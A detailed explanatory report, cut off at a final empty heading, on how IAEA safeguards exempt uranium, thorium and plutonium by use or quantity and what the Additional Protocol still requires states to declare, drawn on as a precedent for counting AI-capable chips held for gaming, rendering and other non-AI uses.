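# Declaring exempted nuclear material and AI-capable chips held for non-AI purposes

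## What do nuclear declarations count, and what would an AI equivalent count?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which consist of accounting, reporting and inspection, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of this material is in reactors, fuel plants and storage sites, but industry also uses uranium and thorium in radiation shields, alloys and ceramics, and some measuring instruments contain a gram or less of plutonium. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt such material from routine accounting. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires states that have accepted it to declare much of the exempted material anyway.

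Governments may face a similar question about computer chips. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of very capable AI systems and check compliance partly by counting the processors used for it. Many processors that could contribute to such training belong to people who play games, render films, run scientific simulations or mine cryptocurrency. An agreement could require a declaration of those chips, exempt them, or count them only above some threshold. The nuclear rules, in use for half a century, offer a precedent.

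### What safeguards verify

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Such an agreement covers all source or special fissionable material that the state uses for peaceful nuclear purposes, on its own soil or in operations it controls abroad (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). Nearly all of these agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model text that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971.

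The negotiators of that text focused on material because they saw obtaining it as the main hurdle to building a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The state reports what it holds and how its stocks change. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' records and with their own counts and measurements, normally at agreed points inside declared facilities.

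IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of a material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 20 tonnes for depleted uranium or thorium. The unit therefore weights each material by how much of it a weapon would take, so 8 kilograms of plutonium count as much as 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

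Full safeguards procedures apply only once uranium or thorium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Under the 1971 model, a state does not have to provide detailed accounts of ore, or of concentrate below that purity, but it must report exports and imports of such material unless they are for specifically non-nuclear purposes.

### Two classes of nuclear material

Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate. Special fissionable material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. This legal division follows the physics fairly closely. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which neutrons of any energy can split and which can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one by itself. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235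 and leaves depleted uranium as waste. Reactors can also turn source material into special fissionable material, because uranium-238 that captures a neutron decays into plutonium-239, and thorium-232 becomes uranium-233 in the same way.

Source material, such as natural uranium or thorium, is at least one large industrial step away from a weapon. The IAEA estimates a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn natural uranium or thorium into finished weapon components, and 7 to 10 days if it started with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. Both estimates assume the state already has the necessary plants and has tested its processes.

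The non-nuclear uses of uranium and thorium rely on properties unrelated to fission. Uranium is about 70 per cent denser than lead and stops gamma rays well, so a fairly thin layer can shield the radioactive sources that hospitals and industrial radiographers use. Depleted uranium is also cheap because it is left over from enrichment. Metallurgists have alloyed it to make compact counterweights for aircraft, and potters long used uranium oxides for yellow and orange glazes. Thorium oxide, which melts at a very high temperature, has served in heat-resistant ceramics and lamp mantles. But a shielding block is still nearly pure uranium-238, and a state with a reactor and a separation plant could in principle use it to make plutonium.

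### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the NPT, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received IAEA inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a secret programme to enrich uranium by several methods and to design a weapon. Part of the work had taken place at the Tuwaitha research centre, where inspectors had been visiting two research reactors and a fuel laboratory that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and run enrichment equipment in other buildings on the site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter.

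Rosenthal and colleagues report that Iraq correctly declared the large quantities of uranium concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse them. Meanwhile, it produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate at a plant at Al Qaim and fed this into the secret programme. This concentrate was not pure enough for full safeguards to apply, so the IAEA received no information about where it was or how much Iraq was making. It amounted to several significant quantities on the IAEA's own scale. Some exempted material also went into the secret research.

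These findings drew attention to the difference between a correct declaration, in which everything is accurate, and a complete one, from which nothing is missing. The IAEA had a duty to check both, but spent nearly all its effort on correctness. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute this partly to the model text and partly to habit, because the agency could already request special inspections at other places but officials had come to see such requests as confrontational. The older rules could still be effective. In North Korea in 1992 and 1993, the IAEA used them, together with environmental samples and American satellite images, to show that the government's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. This was easier because the suspect activities were at or beside declared facilities.

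Member states spent five years reviewing the system and then negotiated the new agreement between July 1996 and April 1997. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), a state declares much more of its nuclear programme: mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, exports of specialised equipment, and certain holdings of material that it has exempted or never refined. Inspectors get "complementary access" to the declared locations and some others, usually at 24 hours' notice. When a state has both agreements fully in operation, the IAEA can draw conclusions about whether the state has undeclared material, as well as about what happened to the material it declared.

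States accepted the protocol's new declarations only after limiting what they covered and how they would be checked. The protocol bars the IAEA from checking them "mechanistically or systematically" and requires it to keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum consistent with the protocol's aims. An early proposal called for reporting and verifying both imports and exports of equipment, but states agreed only to report exports. As Rosenthal and colleagues note, the final lists of reportable manufacturing and exports contain no dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Chips are dual-use goods almost by definition, so the protocol's lists give less guidance on them than its treatment of uranium does.

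The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The other 47 were not bound by its wider duties.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, without changing the weights. Proposals to limit AI development concentrate on training because most new capabilities come from it, though training and inference run on the same chips.

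The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. When a language model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training needs about 4 more to work out how each weight should change. The usual estimate for the whole run is therefore

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

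Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

Graphics processors suit AI work because drawing graphics requires similar arithmetic. A frame of a video game has millions of pixels, and the colour of each comes from much the same short calculation, so chip designers built processors with thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data at once. Placing a three-dimensional object on the screen means multiplying its coordinates by small grids of numbers, known as matrices. The layers of an AI model consist mainly of multiplications with far larger matrices. Once manufacturers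 supplied software that let programmers use the arithmetic units for other calculations, the owner of a gaming card could also train a small model on it. An AI accelerator built for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100, differs mostly in having more and faster memory and quick links to other chips. Those links are important for large models because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results during a training run.

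Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so a chip a tenth as fast counts as 0.1. At half their top speed, a thousand H100s would finish a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 140 days, while sixteen would need about 24 years.

The H100-equivalent plays roughly the same role for chips as the significant quantity does for nuclear material, but it is a looser measure. A chip's value in H100-equivalents changes with the number format. The measure also ignores memory and the links between chips, so ten thousand gaming cards in ten thousand homes might add up to a thousand H100-equivalents without being able to do what a thousand H100s do in one building. More fundamentally, eight kilograms of plutonium is an estimate of what a bomb requires, and that requirement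 hardly changes. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and add that better algorithms and data keep raising what developers can get from the same number of FLOP.

### Agreements that would count chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training runs in FLOP, locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead have each company log all the computing it uses, in hours of processor time, and label every job as research, inference or another kind of work. They argue that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown and would need stronger auditing. The choice between the two approaches matters to owners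 of gaming cards because a chip register needs a rule for those cards, while a log of AI companies' workloads can leave them out.

As of early December 2026, no agreement of this sort is in force. In September, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach. Later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, they reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, which the US Treasury secretary described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither arrangement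 limits training or provides for counting chips. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking for a multilateral framework by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Drafters of an AI framework will face the same difficulty as the nuclear negotiators. If the count excludes material or hardware because of its present use, an uncounted reserve accumulates that its owner can use without changing any declared figure. Iraq's uranium from Al Qaim was such a reserve, and a country's gaming cards and cryptocurrency mining machines might be another, depending on how much AI training they could do. If the count includes everything, paperwork and perhaps inspections extend to radiography firms, animation studios and teenage gamers, who take no part in the activities of concern. Rosenthal and colleagues think some omissions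 were essential in 1970 to keep safeguards affordable and focused on the most significant material. They also note that the technical case for some of these omissions weakened as enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and easier to obtain.

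## When does nuclear material leave safeguards because of its use or small quantity?

The rules that keep some uranium, thorium and plutonium out of a state's routine accounts are in INFCIRC/153, the 1971 model agreement published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Eight of its 116 paragraphs are relevant. Paragraphs 33 and 34 set the point at which accounting starts. Paragraphs 11, 13 and 35 cover termination, which ends safeguards on material that is gone or beyond practical recovery. Paragraphs 36 to 38 cover exemption, under which the material remains recoverable but the state no longer has to account for it routinely. A state's own agreement may number its articles differently, but IAEA guidance uses the model's numbering.

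### Where accounting starts

Under paragraph 33, safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34(c), the full procedures start when sufficiently pure material leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a state imports such material. Uranium concentrate usually falls between these two stages, so the state only has to report imports and exports of it, except those for specifically non-nuclear purposes.

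A state does not have to apply for this exception. If a pottery firm imports concentrate for glazes, its government can decide that the purpose is non-nuclear and send no report. INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA no part in that decision, though the Additional Protocol later required states to report large shipments.

Once material has passed the starting point, a non-nuclear purpose no longer automatically keeps it out of the accounts. Depleted uranium comes from enrichment plants, so the metal in a radiation shield passed the starting point before it was cast. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017) is a template for the detailed procedures that each state agrees with the agency. It requires a state's first report to include material that industry already uses for non-nuclear purposes, if someone could recover it or put it directly into nuclear work. The state must then apply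 for the material's release.

### Can anyone get the material back?

Under paragraph 11, safeguards end once the IAEA determines that a reactor or other process has consumed the material, that dilution has made it useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or that it has become "practicably irrecoverable". Under paragraph 13, a state that wants to use material outside the nuclear industry, such as in alloys or ceramics, must agree with the IAEA on the circumstances in which safeguards may end.

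For material in non-nuclear use to leave safeguards, paragraph 35 requires the state and the IAEA to agree that it is practicably irrecoverable. Paragraph 13, read alone, might suggest that the use is enough. If material in the same kinds of use is still recoverable, the IAEA exempts it under paragraph 36(b) at the state's request.

The choice between termination and exemption depends on how easily the material can be recovered, and the purpose may be the same in both cases. Uranium oxide in a thin glaze on thousands of tiles would be a good candidate for termination, because recovering the uranium would mean collecting the tiles and dissolving the glaze for very little metal. A depleted uranium shield weighing a few hundred kilograms qualifies only for exemption, because it is a single piece of nearly pure metal that a worker could unbolt and melt down.

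INFCIRC/153 sets no threshold of concentration, cost or processing time beyond which material counts as practicably irrecoverable. The state and the IAEA decide case by case, and the state has to explain its reasoning in writing. If the state considers recovery from residues impracticable or undesirable "for the time being", safeguards continue, and paragraph 35 requires the two to consult on suitable measures. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes a similar arrangement, called retained waste, for stored material that seems unrecoverable for now. The operator takes the material off the inventory of the accounting area, but it remains under safeguards and goes back on the inventory if someone retrieves it.

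The rules for non-nuclear use were looser before 1971. The earlier safeguards system, whose 1968 text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), allowed safeguards to end on irrecoverable material. A separate paragraph on alloys and ceramics covered only source material. It required the state and the IAEA to agree on the circumstances of termination, but did not require the material to be irrecoverable. The system had no exemption based on use. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 extended the paragraph to all nuclear material, made irrecoverability a condition of termination, and created an exemption for material that did not meet that condition.

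Most chips would count as recoverable under a test like this, since their owners can switch them to AI work by loading different software.

### Exemption by use

Paragraph 36 provides three grounds for exemption by use. Paragraph 36(a) covers a few grams or less of special fissionable material used as a sensing component in an instrument. Paragraph 36(b) covers recoverable material used in non-nuclear activities. Paragraph 36(c) covers plutonium containing more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. This isotope gives off about half a watt of heat per gram, which makes it valuable for long-lived spacecraft power supplies but very difficult to use in a weapon. The IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantity for plutonium also excludes material with that much plutonium-238.

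The important provision for ordinary industry and medicine is 36(b). The IAEA's 2004 guidelines discuss a hospital with depleted uranium shielding in a radiation therapy unit. Unless the state obtains an exemption, the hospital is a "location outside facilities", the agency's term for a place that customarily holds a small amount of nuclear material. The state must then give the IAEA the user's name and address, describe how the material is used and accounted for, and report changes. The guidelines describe exemption as a preferred way to deal with such places. A hospital that holds only exempted material stops being a location outside facilities, although the state may still have some duties to declare the material under the Additional Protocol.

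Paragraph 36(b) has no upper limit on quantity. In one sample declaration in the 2004 guidelines, a casting company in the invented state of Ruritania holds 12.5 tonnes of exempted depleted uranium, containing 0.6 per cent uranium-235, for making gamma shielding. Ruritania could not have exempted that much on grounds of quantity, because the limit for depleted uranium of that composition is 10 tonnes.

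### Exemption by quantity

Under paragraph 37, a state can also have material exempted simply because there is little of it. The limits apply to everything the state has exempted under this paragraph at any one time, so ten laboratories share one allowance. They are:

- 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, calculated by a weighting formula
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and depleted uranium above 0.5 per cent enrichment, taken together
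- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5 per cent
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The IAEA's Board of Governors can raise these amounts, but only for all states alike.

The IAEA's handbook describes material exempted by quantity as exempt for nuclear purposes, and material exempted by use as exempt for non-nuclear ones. The request form reflects this difference by requiring a state to give the intended use only when it relies on paragraph 36(a) or 36(b). Ruritania's quantity exemptions include plutonium for examining fuel that has been in a reactor and enriched uranium for experimental fuel. A research laboratory can therefore work with a few grams of weapons-usable material outside routine accounting, as long as the national total stays under the ceiling.

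The weighting formula makes different special fissionable materials comparable. If *w* is the weight of the material and *e* its enrichment as a fraction (0.05 for 5 per cent), the amount that counts towards the kilogram is:

- for plutonium, *w*
- for uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, *w* × *e*
- for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent but above the natural level, *w* × 5*e*²

For enriched uranium, *w* × *e* is the weight of uranium-235 it contains. Below 20 per cent enrichment, the factor of 5*e* makes each gram of uranium-235 count for less, because a state would have to enrich the material further before it could use it in a weapon. At 5 per cent enrichment, a gram of uranium-235 counts as a quarter of a gram, and at 2 per cent as a tenth. The two uranium formulas give the same answer at exactly 20 per cent, where 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, so there is no advantage in keeping enrichment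 just below that level.

Ruritania's sample declaration contains four entries under paragraph 37. One site has 10 grams of plutonium and 60 grams of uranium enriched to 2 per cent. A university has 35 grams of uranium enriched to 40 per cent, and a research institute has 1 gram of plutonium in a neutron source. The calculation is:

| Material | Weight | Calculation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
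| Plutonium | 10 g | 10 × 1 | 10 g |
| Plutonium | 1 g | 1 × 1 | 1 g |
| Uranium at 40% | 35 g | 35 × 0.4 | 14 g |
| Uranium at 2% | 60 g | 60 × 5 × 0.02² | 0.12 g |
| **Total** | | | **25.12 g** |

Ruritania has used about 2.5 per cent of its 1,000 grams. The 60 grams of low-enriched uranium, more than half the weight on the list, hardly affect the total. The casting company's 12.5 tonnes do not count towards it, because they are exempt because of their use.

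### How large are the limits?

The table compares the IAEA's current significant quantities with the most a state could exempt under paragraph 37 if it used the relevant allowance for only one material.

| Material | Most a state could exempt | Significant quantity | Exemption as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | one eighth |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 1 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one twenty-fifth |
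| Uranium enriched to 5% | 80 kg, containing 4 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about one nineteenth |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 10 t | all |
| Depleted uranium above 0.5% | 10 t | 20 t | half |
| Depleted uranium at or below 0.5% | 20 t | 20 t | all |
| Thorium | 20 t | 20 t | all |

The limits are much stricter for material close to weapons use. A significant quantity is the amount of a material that the IAEA thinks a bomb might take. A state can exempt at most an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, but it can exempt a full significant quantity each of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium at the same time. This larger allowance for source material is partly justified because inspectors have other chances to notice the plants that would turn it into weapons material.

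Exemption by use weakens the comparison, since a state could hold additional recoverable shielding or alloy stock under 36(b) that doesn't count toward these limits. A limit judged against the amount needed for a bomb also does little to prevent research, because a few grams are enough to practise the chemistry of separating plutonium. Some of Iraq's exempted material went into secret research of this general kind.

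The figures are older than the NPT. The 1968 text in the NPT Briefing Book has the same four limits and the same weighting formula. At that time safeguards covered only particular supplies or facilities that states had placed under them, so the limits applied only to that part of a country's material. INFCIRC/153 applied the same figures to nearly all the nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful programme. Its negotiators dropped some of the older text's exemptions based on reactor size, including one for plutonium in the fuel of any reactor that produced no more than 100 grams of it a year.

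The paragraph 37 limits were written to release small amounts of material from accounting, but since 1974 the IAEA has also used them to decide how closely it looks at whole countries. Under the small quantities protocol introduced that year, a state that had less nuclear material than these limits, and none in a nuclear facility, could suspend most of the detailed safeguards procedures. It did not have to send a first inventory or admit inspectors for routine visits. In 2005 the Board of Governors recognised this as a weakness and approved a revised protocol that restored both duties. The revised protocol keeps the same quantity limits but is not available to a state that has decided to build a nuclear facility.

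### Who asks and who decides

A company or hospital applies through its national safeguards authority, which sends the request to the IAEA. The IAEA's model form for exemption requires the material's weight, chemical and physical form, enrichment and present location, and the paragraph on which the state relies. It also requires the date when the material goes into non-nuclear use, for a shield or an alloy, or leaves its accounting area, for a quantity exemption. An IAEA official signs the same sheet under the words "Exemption granted as above". The form for termination has an additional line where the state explains why it thinks the material will be irrecoverable.

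The IAEA has more discretion over terminating safeguards than over exempting material from them. To terminate safeguards, it must either find that the material is consumed, diluted or irrecoverable, or reach an agreement with the state. Under paragraphs 36 and 37, however, it "shall" exempt material that meets the conditions. It can check whether a request meets them, but the wording leaves it little room to refuse a request because the state seems untrustworthy.

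After approval, the state lists the release in its next inventory change report, which is due within 30 days of the end of the month. The codes are TU for termination because of non-nuclear use, EU for exemption by use and EQ for exemption by quantity. The IAEA advises both the operator and the national authority to keep their own records of exempted material. This material no longer appears in the ordinary accounts, so without those records a state could not show that it was within the paragraph 37 limits.

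The United States, which as a nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards voluntarily, follows much the same procedure. Under *§ 75.26 Exemption from IAEA safeguards* (2018), a rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear activities, the US government may request an exemption. If the IAEA grants it, the commission promptly notifies the company or institution that holds the material. The rule has the same three grounds as paragraph 36, but all material exempted on those grounds must stay within the quantity limits in the US safeguards agreements. The model text applies its limits only to exemption by quantity.

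### What brings material back

Under paragraph 38, safeguards must apply again if someone is going to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material. Otherwise, if a store held 50 kilograms of safeguarded uranium and 5 kilograms of exempted uranium in similar containers, an operator could replace missing safeguarded uranium with exempted uranium, and an inspector's count would still match the books. Under the IAEA's handbook, operators can either keep the exempted material in a separate place or return it to the accounts.

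It is less clear whether exempted material must also return to safeguards if it is processed by itself. The words "together with safeguarded nuclear material" in paragraph 38 could apply to both processing and storage, or to storage alone. The IAEA's glossary supports the broader rule, under which any processing requires the material's return. A firm that began to recover uranium from old shields would then have to return it to safeguards even if the firm kept no other nuclear material. However, the glossary has no legal status, so a state could contest this reading.

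To return material to safeguards, the state completes another form, and for quantity exemptions the IAEA fills in how much remains exempted under the same limit. If Ruritania's university returned its 35 grams of enriched uranium, the national total would fall from 25.12 to 11.12 grams, leaving room under the limit for another laboratory's material.

The accounting system has no equivalent entry for terminated material because nobody expects it to reappear. If it does, the handbook advises recording it as an accidental gain, with a note explaining what happened.

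INFCIRC/153 also lets a state withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. Under paragraph 14, safeguards resume as soon as the material re-enters a peaceful nuclear activity, and until then the state must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. Paragraph 38 does not require safeguards to resume when exempted material changes use. If a radiography firm closed and left its exempted shields in a warehouse with no other nuclear material, that paragraph would not bring them back under safeguards, even though they were exempted because they were in non-nuclear use.

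## What must a state still declare about exempted and unrefined material?

A state with an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA each year about much of the material that its routine accounts leave out. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) sets out this duty in Article 2.a.(vi), for uranium and thorium not yet refined enough for fuel or enrichment, and in Article 2.a.(vii), for material that the IAEA has exempted because of its small quantity or its use.

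The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) describe how to fill in the forms, with sample entries for the fictional state of Ruritania. The guidelines are advice, and only the protocol binds a state, but with minor exceptions every state that filed declarations before 2004 followed an earlier version of them. The 2004 edition is still the one on the IAEA's website and in the reference list of its 2022 glossary.

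### Unrefined source material

Article 2.a.(vi) mostly concerns uranium concentrate, usually the oxide U₃O₈, which mills produce from ore. A state must declare every location that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium in unrefined form. These weights refer to the element alone. U₃O₈ is about 85 per cent uranium, so a location passes the threshold at roughly 11.8 tonnes of the oxide.

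Each entry gives the holder's name and address, the chemical composition, the quantity and the use or intended use. The duty applies to nuclear and non-nuclear uses alike, and the state marks which is which with a code:

- N for nuclear, meaning work connected with the nuclear fuel cycle, including research
- NN for non-nuclear, meaning everything else
- ND for not designated, where nobody has yet settled on a use

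Ruritania's first declaration and its first update, three months later, contain these holdings:

| Holder | Element | October 2001 | December 2001 | Code | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Roger Milling | Uranium | 58 t | 60 t | NN | Paint |
| Rockwin Conversion | Uranium | 184 t | 174 t | N | Conversion for enrichment |
| Heavy Metals, Inc. | Uranium | 376 t | 370 t | NN | Ceramics |
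| National stockpile | Uranium | 1,000 t | 1,010 t | ND | None yet |
| Smaller sites combined | Uranium | 16 t | 15 t | NN | Ceramics |
| Smaller sites combined | Thorium | 24 t | 20 t | N | Conversion for fuel |

Under the protocol, the intended-use code only indicates to the IAEA what the owner plans to do with the material. It does not determine whether the state must declare it. Heavy Metals and Rockwin hold the same compound, and Heavy Metals has twice as much. If the code determined what had to be declared, Ruritania could leave out 376 tonnes of uranium, more than 37 significant quantities, because a ceramics firm owns it.

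The ND code covers stockpiles and material awaiting export. It applies to about 60 per cent of Ruritania's declared uranium. Without such a category, a state could argue that a stockpile with no settled purpose belonged on neither list. A register of computer chips would need a similar category for chips in a distributor's warehouse, which might go to a games retailer or a data centre.

### The national total and the one-tonne floor

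Locations with more than 1 tonne of uranium but no more than 10 do not need their own entries. The state adds them together and declares the sum if it exceeds 10 tonnes. If *u* is the number of tonnes at each site, the rule is:

national total = sum of *u* over all sites where 1 < *u* ≤ 10.

For thorium, the state adds up the holdings of sites with between 1 and 20 tonnes each, and declares the total if it exceeds 20 tonnes. Ruritania's 16 tonnes of uranium could be held by four potteries with 4 tonnes each. The entry does not name the sites. Its location column contains only the words "Ruritania aggregates" and a reference to the one-tonne minimum.

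Sites with a tonne or less of uranium don't count toward the national total. A country with 1,000 sites of 0.9 tonnes each would hold 900 tonnes, or 90 significant quantities, and have no holdings to declare. A country with ten sites of 1.1 tonnes each would have to declare them, because together they hold 11 tonnes. The protocol limits the undeclared amount to 10 tonnes nationwide for sites that hold more than a tonne but too little to need their own entry, but it sets no national limit for sites with a tonne or less.

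The floor spares small potteries and laboratories some paperwork, and a state would find it hard to build up 900 tonnes in this way without leaving traces elsewhere. Article 2.a.(v) requires it to declare its uranium mines and concentration plants, however small, and its total annual production. Ruritania's list includes a fertiliser company whose plant can recover one tonne of uranium a year from phosphate. A state must also declare imports of unrefined uranium for non-nuclear purposes once they pass 10 tonnes in a year, so importing 900 tonnes within that limit would take 90 years.

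These cross-checks work less well in a country with its own mines and a ceramics industry. Ruritania produces 250 tonnes of uranium a year. The IAEA can compare that figure with the country's stocks and declared exports, but no one has to declare uranium once it is in finished goods or report how much went into them. The government could attribute a shortfall to tiles that potteries had already sold.

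A similar floor for chips would leave a much larger gap, because gaming cards have far more than 1,000 owners and almost all of them would fall below it.

### Imports and exports

Article 2.a.(vi) narrows the 1971 model's exception for concentrate traded for non-nuclear purposes. A state must declare any non-nuclear export of more than 10 tonnes of unrefined uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. It must also declare smaller exports to the same country if they add up to more than the threshold in a year.

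Ruritania made three such exports to Smalitania, another invented state: 4.2 tonnes of uranium in October, 3.2 in November and 4.9 in December. Each is under 10 tonnes, but they add up to 12.3, so each needs its own dated entry. The October shipment travelled through a third country, Transitania, but still counts towards Smalitania's total because the form records the destination separately from any stop on the way.

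A state adds up its imports for the whole country, whatever their origin. One Ruritanian company imported 7.6 tonnes of uranium for paint and another imported 4.5 tonnes for ceramics. The total of 12.1 tonnes exceeds the 10-tonne threshold, so the state declares both imports. Neither company could have known from its own records that the country had passed the threshold, so the government needs information from companies that import well under 10 tonnes to tell whether it has anything to declare.

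Because of this difference, exporters' and importers' declarations do not always match. A country could export 9 tonnes to each of ten others, a total of 90 tonnes, and declare nothing. If one of those customers bought another 9 tonnes from a different country, it would have to declare both purchases, even though neither seller had declared a sale. The IAEA compares the two sets of declarations, but an import without a matching export may still comply with the rules.

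### Exempted material

Under Article 2.a.(vii)(a), a state must declare the amount, use and location of all material it has exempted by quantity. There is no minimum, so Ruritania has to list even the single gram of plutonium in its research institute's neutron source. States report plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. They list each material at each address on a separate line.

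Article 2.a.(vii)(b) requires much less for material exempted by use. A state must declare this material only if a location holds more than the amount in paragraph 37 of the 1971 model, such as 20 tonnes of thorium. The requirement ends once the material is in its "non-nuclear end-use form", meaning the finished product. The state may estimate the quantities.

| | Unrefined source material | Exempted by quantity | Exempted by use |
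|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that requires an entry for a location | More than 10 t of uranium or 20 t of thorium | Any | More than the paragraph 37 amount |
| Smaller holdings | Added up nationally if above 1 t per site | Declared individually | Left out |
| Estimates | Allowed | No express permission | Allowed |
| Finished non-nuclear products | Left out | Still declared | Left out |

The difference makes sense given what states usually exempt. Exemptions by quantity can cover plutonium and highly enriched uranium, while exemptions by use mostly cover depleted uranium, which is much harder to turn into a weapon.

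The rule on use exemptions has no national total, so it can leave more material undeclared than the one-tonne floor does. Ten foundries with 9 tonnes each of depleted uranium at 0.6 per cent enrichment would hold 90 tonnes, and the state would not have to declare any of it under this article. At 0.5 per cent or below, the threshold is 20 tonnes, and the same foundries could hold 200 tonnes. But the IAEA knows more about this material than about unrefined uranium in small lots, because it approved each exemption on a form that gives the quantity and location, though it might not hear about later changes.

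Article 2.a.(vii) covers material exempted because of its quantity or its non-nuclear use, but not sensing components in instruments or plutonium rich in plutonium-238. Under this article, Ruritania therefore has to declare the gram of plutonium in its neutron source, but it wouldn't have to declare a gram exempted as part of a measuring instrument.

### When material becomes a finished product

ABC Casting Co., the Ruritanian firm that makes gamma shielding, had 12,500 kilograms of exempted depleted uranium in October 2001 and 10,500 at the end of December. Presumably the other 2,000 kilograms went into finished shields. Its uranium contains 0.6 per cent uranium-235, so the 10-tonne limit applies, and the remaining stock is 500 kilograms above it. At the same rate of production, the stock would fall below the limit within a month, and the firm would not appear in the next annual declaration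 even if it still had more than 9 tonnes of uncast metal.

The declaration threshold depends on the enrichment level. The uranium left over from enrichment plants commonly contains 0.2 to 0.3 per cent uranium-235, for which the threshold is 20 tonnes. If ABC used that material, Ruritania would not have had to declare even the original 12,500 kilograms. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives the example of a shielding manufacturer with 21,500 kilograms, which the state must declare because it is more than 20 tonnes.

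The protocol doesn't define "non-nuclear end-use form". Under the 2016 guidance, uranium oxide that a company will use to make ceramics is not yet in that form, because it is still feed material for a process. A fired tile clearly is in that form. A drum of mixed pigment is harder to classify, because it is a finished product for the company that sells it but a raw material for the pottery that buys it. The state would have to decide, and the guidelines recommend asking the IAEA when in doubt.

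The protocol also leaves some doubt about whether a state must declare the metal from a finished shield that has been melted down. The metal is no longer in its end-use form, so a state with more than the threshold amount at one place would seem to have to declare it. But Article 2.a.(vii)(b) refers to material "not yet" in that form, and a government could argue that these words cover only metal on its way to becoming a product.

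The cut-off for uranium has some physical basis, because turning shields or tiles back into feed material takes furnaces or chemical processing, and this gets harder the more thinly the uranium is spread. A graphics processor, however, can do the same calculations inside a finished gaming computer as it could in the box, so an AI agreement that stopped counting chips at retail sale would be relying on the chips being difficult to collect.

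### Annual figures without full accounts

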